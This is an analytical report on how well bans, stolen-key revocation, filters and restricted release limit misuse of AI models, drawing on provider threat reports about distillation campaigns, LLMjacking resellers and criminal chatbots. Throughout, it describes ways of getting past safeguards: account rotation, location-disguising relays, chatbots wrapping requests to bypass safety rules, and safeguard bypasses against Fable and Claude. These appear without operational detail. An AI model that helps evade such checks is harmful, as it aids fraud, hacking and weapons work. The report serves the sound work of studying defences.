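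Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba "quickly shifted" its traffic to the second. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic gave US senators a much lower count of 28.8 million exchanges in the 45 days to 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. The two counts overlap. If Anthropic used the same method for both, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, which is more than three times the earlier rate. But the later count may instead be higher because Anthropic linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba as its investigation went on.

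Anthropic does not say when the ban happened, how long the move took or how much traffic there was just before and after it. The case is good evidence that Alibaba regained access, but it does not show whether the ban reduced the campaign, or for how long.

The September report is also evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax returned after Anthropic exposed their campaigns in February, since all three appear in it again. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Together that is more than twice the 16 million it had attributed to all three companies in February, though the periods may differ in length. MiniMax had set up a shell company that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect the conversations of customers who bought that access.

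### How many accounts did the other companies use?

Moonshot and Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, also spread their requests over many accounts. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured, for use in training its GLM models. The table covers the periods for which Anthropic gives the number of both accounts and exchanges, and the last column divides exchanges by accounts.

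| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| Zhipu | Ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |

If each account cost $10, the hypothetical price used earlier, replacement accounts would have cost Moonshot about 18 cents per exchange and Zhipu about a third of a cent. The real difference may be smaller, because Moonshot's accounts may also have handled other traffic and many accounts in both pools may have stayed open after the count ended.

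Both pools show how these companies prepared for bans, since losing one account out of 273 or 5,380 hardly matters, but neither is a recorded case of a company returning after a ban. Zhipu did give up on Anthropic's Fable model, but because of the model's stronger safeguards, not because of a ban.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has used the Alibaba figures to ask US politicians for help. Its report includes no response from those companies. Anthropic can see the traffic to its own models, so its count of exchanges is probably more reliable than its attribution of them to a particular company. It says it is highly confident in the attributions, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

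These companies are also weak evidence about ordinary criminals. They can pay for thousands of accounts, assign engineers to getting around bans, and use millions of answers. Someone writing scam emails has far less money. This difference matters less where small offenders can rent access from the same proxy services. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so at least part of that pool belonged to a shared network.

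### Smaller operators

The clearest case of a smaller operator returning began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, in work planned at a military research institute. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists intended harm.

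Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned every account it could link to the platform, and partners helped take down the relays that disguised its users' locations. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers still reached Claude through other companies that had zero data retention, meaning that the content of requests is not stored.

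However, the operator had changed the service. Before the bans, the service sent a request to a competitor's model if Claude refused it. Afterwards, it sent biology requests straight to more permissive models, and the operator ran a test before each release that failed if such a request reached Claude. The filter is a more likely reason for this change than the bans, because it had blocked all the exchanges about the grant application. Some of the biology work still reached Claude, which later helped edit documents from the same chikungunya research. These documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

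This operator therefore both returned to Anthropic and moved part of the work elsewhere. A survey that classified each banned user as either "returned" or "displaced" would misdescribe this case.

Some individuals also prepare for bans. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in Bengali. An Iranian malware developer used free accounts spread across 16 one-person organisations. Anthropic banned both and has not reported that either returned. It expects the person in Bangladesh to try again and has built detectors for that person's habits.

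Banned users may also have no need to open another account, because software they have already built with the AI can keep working without it and cause harm for years. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a state agency's surveillance system, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further development but did not affect the system already in use. A group in Yemen that was using Claude to develop missile guidance software had likewise built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

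### Returning operations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one clear case of an operation returning after a ban. Stop News was a covert Russian influence operation, apparently run by a marketing company. It praised Russia's role in Africa, criticised France, the United States and Ukraine, and published on websites posing as news outlets. OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024, and a year later reported banning more accounts that were producing content for the same websites.

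The operators had previously made unusually heavy use of AI-generated images, but now they mainly asked for text, including scripts for short news videos. They appeared to make the videos with other companies' AI tools. The French agency VIGINUM also saw a sharp fall in the operation's AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings.

OpenAI does not say when the operators opened the new accounts. One of the operation's TikTok videos dates from January 2025, so the operation was active within about three months of the first exposure, but it may not have been using ChatGPT by then. Its audience remained small: by August 2025 its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operators returned to ChatGPT after the ban with little sign of harm, but the operation had never been shown to have much influence before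 the ban either.

Other actors were later found using a different company's models. In 2024 OpenAI banned an influence operation it called A2Z, and in 2025 Anthropic disrupted an operation that OpenAI linked to the same actor. Anthropic also found a person in Kenya producing batches of 50 political tweets, after OpenAI had warned Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform. Both cases look like displacement, but the actors may have been using both companies' models all along. To find out, the companies would need to compare when the accounts were opened with when the bans took place.

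OpenAI also says that scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, usually with some changes to avoid detection, but it gives no figures for how many try or succeed. In one example, WhatsApp banned fake investment groups run by a scam centre that probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers then wrote messages telling their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. Unlike most banned AI users, they had to explain the disruption to people whose trust they needed.

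Recognising a returning operation can be difficult even for investigators with access to account records. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that probably came from China. An X account connected to one group had posted the same images of the Philippine president as an operation exposed in October 2025. OpenAI decided this was not enough to prove a connection. The operators might have been the same people, colleagues, or strangers copying popular material. The other group's operators planned to keep backup social media accounts and separate their activities so that platforms would not connect them.

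### Why silence is not proof of exit

Most published case reports end with the ban. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Date Bait, a romance scam probably run from Cambodia. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. OpenAI banned their accounts and doesn't mention them returning.

The closest equivalent reported by Anthropic involves a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 fraudulent dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and sold coins that users could spend on more messages. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those held by its employees, and notified other AI companies whose models the studio used. Anthropic does not report that the studio returned. These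 two cases are more relevant to ordinary crime than the Alibaba case is, because both groups were trying to make money from individual victims.

After a ban, misusers may stop, return unnoticed or switch to another AI provider, and it can be hard to tell which. For example, OpenAI reported a suspected Chinese attempt to recruit American officials, in which the banned accounts were used to write emails for a supposed consultancy called Nimbus Hub. The consultancy's website later went offline. The people behind it may have given up, or they may have opened another consultancy under a different name.

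In another case, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused and the requests stopped. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI might never have known this if the user had not come back. This followed a refusal and not a ban, but it shows how easily a provider could assume that misuse has ended because the requests have stopped.

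Providers also depend partly on luck and outside help to notice misusers. A tip from WhatsApp led investigators to the scam network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and a tip from Meta led them to an earlier Russian operation. A returning misuser who hides better or attracts no attention on other platforms may therefore leave no public trace.

Suppose that half of banned operations return and the provider recognises one in five of those that do. It would record a return rate of only 10%:

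observed return rate = true return rate × share of returns recognised

The same 10% could also mean that one in ten operations returned and the provider recognised all of them. Without an estimate of the share of returning operations that the provider recognises, a low observed rate is very weak evidence that few return.

The companies also had different amounts of time to see whether banned users returned. Anthropic's September report covers bans up to August, so Anthropic could have watched the latest cases for only a few weeks. Stop News could have stayed away from ChatGPT for months and still been counted as returning in OpenAI's report a year later.

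### What ban totals can show

Published totals do not solve the problem of selected cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the source of the 11.4 million bans mentioned earlier, does not separate fraud and hacking from other breaches of the company's rules. It also counts accounts rather than people, so Alibaba's first pool would add nearly 5,000 times as much to such a total as a scammer with one account.

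A total of this kind mixes the number of misusers with how often the provider catches each of them:

banned accounts = misusers × average number of bans per misuser

For example, 1,000 persistent misusers who each lose an account once a week would produce 26,000 bans in 26 weeks. If half of them then gave up and the provider caught the others twice as often, the total for the next 26 weeks would be the same despite this large improvement. The total could also double without any increase in misuse if the provider became faster at finding the same people.

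Appeals help to show how many bans were mistakes, but they are little help in measuring how many banned users return. Someone who can buy a replacement account cheaply has little reason to appeal, while a customer who depends on an old account and its saved work has a strong reason to. So the people who appeal are probably unlike the committed misusers whose return matters most.

### The 832 banned cyber accounts

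Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is a more detailed study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Researchers compared each account's activity before the ban with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score.

Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to spread from one computer to others inside a network (lateral movement). The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. With this many accounts, the increase is too large to be due to chance, but it could have several causes.

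Newer users of Claude may have been more dangerous than earlier ones, or the same kinds of people may have become more dangerous because the models improved. Anthropic favours something like the second explanation and calls the data "consistent with" AI raising the threat from attackers. The least skilled users used about 16 different methods on average, and the most skilled used about 20, which suggests that the model was supplying much of the expertise. Over the year, users also shifted from phishing towards activities inside networks they had already broken into. However, Anthropic treats those activities as a sign of higher risk, so the shift doesn't independently support the risk scores.

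Bans could have had the same effect by driving away casual users. For example, 1,000 banned accounts in the first half-year might include 330 that were medium risk or higher and 670 that were low risk. If the number of riskier accounts stayed at 330 and the number of low-risk ones fell by 61%, to about 260, the riskier share would rise from 33% to 56%. The earlier prediction about casual and committed misusers implies this pattern, but the percentages alone are not enough to confirm it.

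Anthropic may also have become better at finding complex operations, or at recognizing scattered requests as parts of a serious attack. If its chance of finding and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, rose about 2.6-fold, that alone would explain the whole increase.

The choice of cases could contribute in a similar way. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from those banned for cyber activity that year because they had enough detail for a thorough assessment. A long, elaborate intrusion leaves more detail than a single request for a phishing email. If investigators spent more time on serious cases in the second half of the year, the sample from those months would look more dangerous even if users had not become more dangerous.

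Improved models probably explain at least part of the rise, since they can now carry out attacks that once required a skilled person, but these data can't show how much. The study follows each account only until its ban and does not report whether any of the 832 accounts belonged to the same people. It is therefore useful for understanding how hackers use AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether bans work.

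### What outsiders would need

To measure the effect of bans, researchers would need a list of banned operations that the provider drew up before it knew which ones returned. The cases in Anthropic's September report cannot serve as that list, because the company describes them as its "most notable and novel". Anthropic came closer to such a list in biology, where it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to certain state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar review of all operations banned in one month, with follow-ups after a week, a month and three months, would show what share of them return.

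Each entry should cover an operation rather than an account and include the evidence that links the operation's accounts. Researchers would also need the number of requests before and after the ban. Otherwise, an operator who returned to ask one question would count the same as Alibaba, which may have returned at full volume.

The provider could estimate how many returns it misses by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose its own detectors find 60 returning operations, tips from other companies find 40, and 20 are on both lists. The tips then suggest that the detectors catch half of all returns, which puts the true number at about 120:

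estimated total = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two lists contain 80 different operations, so about 40 would have escaped both. The estimate assumes that the two methods find operations independently. If both mainly catch the careless ones, the true number is higher.

Even an accurate return rate would not show what the ban achieved, because some misusers would have stopped anyway. The best test would randomize the timing or method of bans. For instance, a provider could ban some networks one account at a time and others only after linking all their accounts, then compare how long each group stayed out. Leaving accounts open longer would be unacceptable if the user were attacking a hospital or working on a weapon. It might be tolerable for minor violations, such as using a model for ordinary work from an unsupported country, but results from such cases might not apply to serious criminals.

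Several providers would still have to compare their records to find out whether banned users had moved to another provider. An independent auditor could match those records without publishing customers' data or revealing to misusers how the detectors work, but would have only limited information about customers with zero data retention.

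## Can revoking stolen keys stop the resale of AI access?

Revoking a stolen key limits one victim's losses, but it probably cannot stop the resale of AI access. Resellers keep many keys and accounts in reserve, and much of their supply doesn't come from theft. They are still the AI misusers who most resemble booters, because they set prices, serve customers and have a reputation to protect. Microsoft has sued one such network, but there appear to be no published figures on how the network's sales changed.

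### Who supplies whom

LLMjacking takes its name from cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has since noticed a "division of labor" between criminals who break into companies and "LLM Mixers", services that combine stolen access and resell it.

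*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the wider market as four layers. Merchants at the top sell payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts and switch to another when a provider flags one. Relays, also called transfer stations, buy capacity from the pools and sell it to the public, with invoices and customer support. End users are at the bottom. The layers overlap, since many operators run both a pool and a relay.

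Resellers also get AI access from stolen keys. Anthropic describes brokers who sell the keys to reseller networks, which use up each key's allowance and then bring in new ones.

Most end users probably have no interest in crime. Lenhard thinks they mainly want cheap models, models unavailable in their country, or answers for training a rival model. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. Sellers like these advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. They take payment in yuan and forward each request through accounts registered abroad.

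Revoking every stolen key would not affect resellers that use free credit instead. Poison Claude, the reseller described earlier, says it uses accounts with free credit. Okta also examined another service, Ecomagent, which claims to use the credit that cloud and AI companies give to startups. Google offers startups up to $350,000 in credit, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000.

Other sellers look for AI systems that companies have left exposed on the internet. These systems may have no key to revoke. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which three linked actors found exposed systems, tested them and sold access. Decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

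### Jet Night and the million-dollar bill

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant team investigated, covers a service called Jet Night. David's *LLMjacking* (2026) reports that Jet Night's unlimited plan costs about $60 a month and that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys. A legitimate plan costs $100–250, according to Tredger's *LLMjacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (2026). Google also linked Jet Night to someone who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

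That is almost $2 per request. Jet Night would need about 16,700 monthly subscriptions at its own prices to cover the bill, so it could hardly offer such a plan if it paid for its customers' usage. The victim was losing about $125,000 an hour if the whole bill came from those eight hours, but the bill may have built up more slowly. Muncaster quotes Google as saying that charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.

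Other victims have lost less. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* mentions a software architect with a $25,000 bill and an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits. Okta and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, each also mention a loss of nearly $1 million, but these may be the same case as Google's.

Jet Night is not especially cheap for this market. Lenhard found a package that gave buyers $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $63. Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent. That seems to mix up the two currencies, since the buyer gets more than $50 of usage per dollar.

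| Seller | Advertised price | Discount from the official price | Claimed or suspected source of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night | About $60 a month | 40–76% | Stolen keys |
| Poison Claude | 5–15% of the official price per token | 85–95% | Accounts with free credit |
| Cheapest of the 49 relays that Lenhard tracks | Varies by package | 97.8% | Not stated |

These discounts suggest that bans and revocations have not made access scarce. But advertised prices are weaker evidence for AI access than for fake Twitter accounts, because a buyer of AI access may not be able to tell which model is answering. The researchers who bought the Twitter accounts could check that they worked.

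### How long does a stolen key last?

Anthropic describes two cases in which attackers used stolen keys for much longer than eight hours. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took AI keys from several organisations they had broken into. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist switched between keys, so it is possible that no single key worked for the whole month.

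Because Anthropic publishes its most notable cases, these show that stolen keys can last for weeks but are no guide to the average.

For a reseller, what matters is how many keys work at any one time. If the supply is steady, this is:

working keys = new keys per day × average life of a key in days

A reseller who obtains ten keys a day, each lasting three weeks, has about 210 working keys at any time. If providers revoked each key after eight hours, the reseller would have three or four, a 98% reduction.

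Three keys could still serve many ordinary customers. In the Google case, one victim's account handled more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Revoking keys quickly enough is also hard. Unit 42 has seen attackers add an exposed key to a resale service within minutes.

A spending limit reduces what each stolen key is worth. At $125,000 an hour, a $1,000 limit would stop the theft in about 29 seconds, before anyone had begun to investigate. A reseller would then need hundreds of keys to get as much use as one unlimited key provided. Unit 42 notes that many providers set no limit by default because they do not want to interrupt customers whose use is unpredictable. An intruder who controls a developer's whole account may also be able to remove the limit or create new keys, so cancelling one key may not end the access.

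Revocation also doesn't clean an infected computer. Anthropic found one scheme in which fake AI services gave visitors software that stole their logins. When a provider reset a victim's account, the software collected the new login and sent it to the attacker, who would regain access after every reset.

A collection of stolen data that criminals released free on Telegram in August 2026 gives some indication of how many keys there are to steal. Okta examined the collection, which covered 5,871 infected computers, and found 24 API keys that still worked, from four AI services. It also found 561 session tokens for Anthropic, 164 of which had not expired. A session token keeps a user logged in without a password, and a thief who copies one may be able to use the account. The yield of working API keys was not high, at about one per 245 computers, but this was a free sample, and criminals sell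 much larger collections by subscription.

### The customer who owns the key

Revoking a stolen key also cuts off its owner, who is usually still using it, whereas banning a reseller's fake account doesn't hurt any honest user. Suppose an online shop uses Claude to answer customers' questions, and a thief copies its key. If Anthropic revokes the key, the thief loses access, but the shop can't answer customers with Claude until someone there creates a new key and installs it wherever the software needs one. Okta reports that some AI providers automatically log affected users out and remove their payment cards, which limits the damage but also interrupts the users' work.

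The provider also has to decide before it is certain. A sudden rise in use could be a theft, or it could be the shop's busiest day of the year. Suppose the provider can revoke the key now or spend an hour checking. If *p* is the chance of theft, *L* is what the thief would spend in that hour and *D* is the cost to the shop of an unnecessary outage, the provider should revoke immediately if:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

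If an outage costs the shop $5,000 and the thief is spending $125,000 an hour, the provider should act when it thinks theft is 4% likely. If the thief is spending only $100, it should wait unless it is 98% sure. This calculation leaves out any harm the thief does with the model, which would justify acting sooner. But it helps explain why careful thieves can keep a key for weeks, while a reseller that serves thousands of customers through one key is easier to notice. The hacktivist's requests, for example, blended in with those of the keys' owners.

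Misuse of a stolen key also appears under the owner's name, so a provider that treated a hospital's stolen key as an ordinary malicious account could ban the hospital. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, adds that stolen access makes attacks much harder to trace to the people behind them.

The two costs in the formula also fall mainly on the customer, who loses the service and often has to pay the thief's bill. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money. The provider therefore has less financial reason to act quickly, though customers who receive such a bill may well switch providers.

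Credentials that expire automatically avoid part of the dilemma. The shop's software would request a new one about every hour, so a stolen copy would soon stop working without any investigation. Okta and Unit 42, which both sell products for managing credentials, recommend this approach. But a thief who remains inside the shop's systems could keep collecting new ones. A newer method ties a login to one device, so a copy is useless elsewhere, but Okta says few websites support it yet.

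### What a free replacement implies about bans

Some sellers promise to replace a banned account at no extra charge, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the *Financial Times* in September 2026. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview, calls the offer "guaranteed access" and says Google found discounts of up to 97%. Hultquist was describing what sellers advertise, without a count of how many make the promise or keep it. Okta also found sellers on Telegram offering money-back guarantees and round-the-clock support, according to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*.

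A replacement guarantee works like a warranty. The seller receives one payment and has to supply as many accounts as the customer needs:

monthly profit = price − cost of an account × (1 + expected number of bans)

The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost $200 a month, so a 97% discount brings the price to $6. If each account costs the seller $1, the seller can supply six a month without losing money. The provider would have to close accounts in less than five days on average to make the guarantee unprofitable. If each account cost $4, one ban during the month would be enough.

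A seller who honours the replacement guarantee and stays in business must expect replacements to cost less than the price customers pay. That could mean that bans are rare, or that they are frequent but accounts are very cheap, and we can't tell which from the guarantee alone. The guarantee suggests, though, that bans happen often enough for customers to worry about them.

The guarantee also makes the seller pay for each new account after a ban, whereas the earlier calculation of access cost per request assumed that the misuser paid. The customer loses only the time it takes to get another login, so a ban might do little to discourage the person whose requests caused it.

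A seller could also make the promise with no intention of keeping it. Okta contacted one who charged $40 for an account on an AI video service and claimed that newly created accounts lasted longer than hacked ones because providers were more likely to shut down hacked accounts. The claim is weak evidence that revocation works, because the seller had a history of cheating customers and the offer turned out to be a trick.

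Prices could provide better evidence. If the same seller charged $6 without a guarantee and $8 with one, the $2 difference would be a rough estimate of what the seller expected to spend on replacements. If that difference rose after a wave of bans, it would suggest that the bans were raising the seller's costs.

### Resellers who do not sell what they advertise

One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers offered cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic does not say how many people signed up. Banning the group's own Claude accounts would have achieved little, because the group did not need Claude to run the service and took the logins it sold from its customers.

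Some resellers also make money from their customers' conversations, which AI companies can use as training data. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used transcripts that data vendors had collected from people using Claude through intermediaries. Anthropic suspects that MiniMax's shell company also resells access in order to collect conversations, partly because it sells no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. This is suggestive, but a reseller might also sell only American models because those are hard for customers in China to get.

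If Anthropic is right, such a reseller could sell access at a loss and make up the difference with the data. Raising its account costs might then not shut it down, even if the same increase would bankrupt Jet Night or Poison Claude.

### Criminal chatbots

Criminal chatbots help their customers write scams, malware or other forbidden material. Some resell access to an ordinary hosted model, passing each question to it with instructions meant to get round its safety rules. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) examined 212 malicious services and projects from 2023 and identified eight underlying models. Some used open-weight models without safety training, and others used hosted models.

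The best-known name is WormGPT. Its creator closed the original service in August 2023 after press attention, but other sellers easily reused the name, as had happened with Silk Road. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two later versions, one built on Grok, xAI's hosted model, and the other on Mixtral, a model by Mistral.

When a chatbot depends on one hosted account, a single ban cuts off all its customers until the operator finds a new account. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer design that avoids this problem, a hacking tool whose buyers supply their own stolen keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The seller runs no model. If a provider revokes a key, one buyer has to find another key, and the tool stays on sale. Bitsight, the security company that found the tool, expects criminals to start selling stolen keys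 specifically to power such software.

Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell by 8.7%, while discussion of AI in general rose by 45%. Earlier in the year, someone had broken into WormGPT and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription details of about 19,000 users. A similar exposure seems to have damaged LockBit, but the drop in chatbot mentions is little evidence of the same effect here, because mentions of phishing fell almost as much (8.5%). Forum mentions are also a poor measure of sales.

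### Has anyone closed a reseller?

The clearest attempt is Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* explains that the network's members used stolen customer credentials to reach AI services, bypassed the safety measures and resold access. Buyers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) concerns the developers of the tools used in the scheme, but the network also included the people who supplied those tools and the users who made the images.

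Microsoft discovered the abuse in July 2024 and revoked the access, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. That was evidently not enough, because Microsoft went to court in December and asked to seize a website central to the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a judge had authorised the seizure by January 2025. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025).

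The lawsuit caused a stir among the network's members, according to ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Continues Crackdown On Global GenAI Cybercrime Network*. That may reflect distrust similar to what followed the LockBit operation, but the account comes from Microsoft and doesn't show that sales fell. The network had also targeted models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so losing access to Microsoft's may not have put it out of business. Microsoft describes work against cybercrime as "often continuous, not one-and-done". There appears to be no published judgment in the case.

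AI companies have had mixed results when they acted without going to court. The operator of the biology platform described earlier was back within days. Anthropic later found another relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its operator had logged in through proxies that Anthropic connected to an account farm it had already banned. The relay and the account farm may have had the same owner or just rented the same proxies, but the earlier ban had left part of the infrastructure in use.

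Companies that provide services to the resellers can also intervene, as they did with Kiwi Farms. Okta told Cloudflare about Poison Claude, a reseller that had accidentally exposed a count of 872 active users. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the reseller's main website, but by 16 July 2026 it had declined to act against a second domain. A warning page may deter new buyers, but existing customers' software connects directly to the reseller and might never display it.

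Researchers could measure the effect of such actions better than the effect of individual account bans, because resellers have to advertise. The market has price-comparison sites, and some relays publish how reliable their service is. Weekly records of prices, failures and surviving sellers would show whether a closure affected the market, much as the weekly visits to booters did.

The sellers in Beijing take payment through WeChat and Alipay, so an American AI company would need the help of Chinese payment companies to repeat PayPal's campaign against booters, which might otherwise seem the most promising precedent.

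## Do filters, identity checks and restricted release hold better than bans?

A reseller can replace a banned account, but the new account has the same filters. Filters and restricted release therefore seem to hold better than bans, though only for the few capabilities they cover. Identity checks work more like bans, but they make the next account more expensive. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, and much of it concerns a model that had been on sale for only about two months.

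A filter removes part of the product but leaves the seller and buyer in place, unlike a takedown or a ban. A banned hacker can regain everything the account could do by opening another, whereas a filter against writing exploits blocks only that ability but applies to every account the hacker could open. Restricted release goes further and keeps the whole model from the public.

### What a filter stops

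Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable, the public version of its most capable model, into four groups. It aims to block everything in the most dangerous group, which includes ransomware and other malware. It also blocks work that both criminals and hired security testers do, such as writing exploits, until it can better confirm who is asking. It allows many lower-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other models could also find, and tries to avoid blocking ordinary debugging.

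Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, an approach it calls a safety margin. Anthropic reports that when Fable launched, its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Even a good filter flags mostly honest people, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are dangerous. A filter that catches 99 of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones will flag about 50,000 sessions, and only about one in 500 of those will be dangerous. The provider could not reasonably ban everyone it flagged, but it can send their requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does.

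Bans still help, because they limit how often someone can try to get past a filter. If *q* is the chance that a dangerous request gets through, *k* is the number of blocked requests the provider tolerates before a ban, and *c* is the cost of a new account, then roughly:

cost of one success = *c* / (*q* × *k*)

If accounts cost $10, each request has a 1% chance of success and the provider bans an account after five blocked requests, one success costs about $200. Without bans, an attacker could keep trying on one account. But a low ban threshold *k* would also shut out security engineers whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers the filter.

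The formula assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier attempts. But someone who finds a reliable way past a filter can use it from any account until the provider fixes it. One AI lab, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to try to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked.

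A fix also reaches every account at once. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such methods. It says that by September it had found no evidence of a bypass of the highest severity in the next version, Fable 5.1.

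### Zhipu's move away from Fable

The best evidence that a filter can hold where bans do not is Zhipu's attempt to collect Fable's cyber abilities as training material before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Zhipu had already prepared for bans by rotating through 273 accounts, and it used public records of software flaws to build hacking exercises. Fable's safeguards degraded these attempts, and Zhipu eventually gave up. More accounts would not have helped, since each would have met the same filters.

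Zhipu's employees switched to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and to another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu collected solutions from the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

The filter therefore protected Fable but may have done little to limit GLM 5.3's hacking skills, because Zhipu found another good teacher model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reporting that its safeguards are stronger than a competitor's.

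A researcher outside the United States used Anthropic's weaker models to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters block such work on its stronger models. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models mainly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis, far less than a stronger model could have given. Price may also have influenced the choice of model, but if Anthropic is right about the filters, they reduced the harm even though the researcher kept an account.

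### Why has Anthropic found so little misuse of Fable?

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Anthropic does not say which case it was, though Zhipu's is the obvious candidate. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions a White House claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

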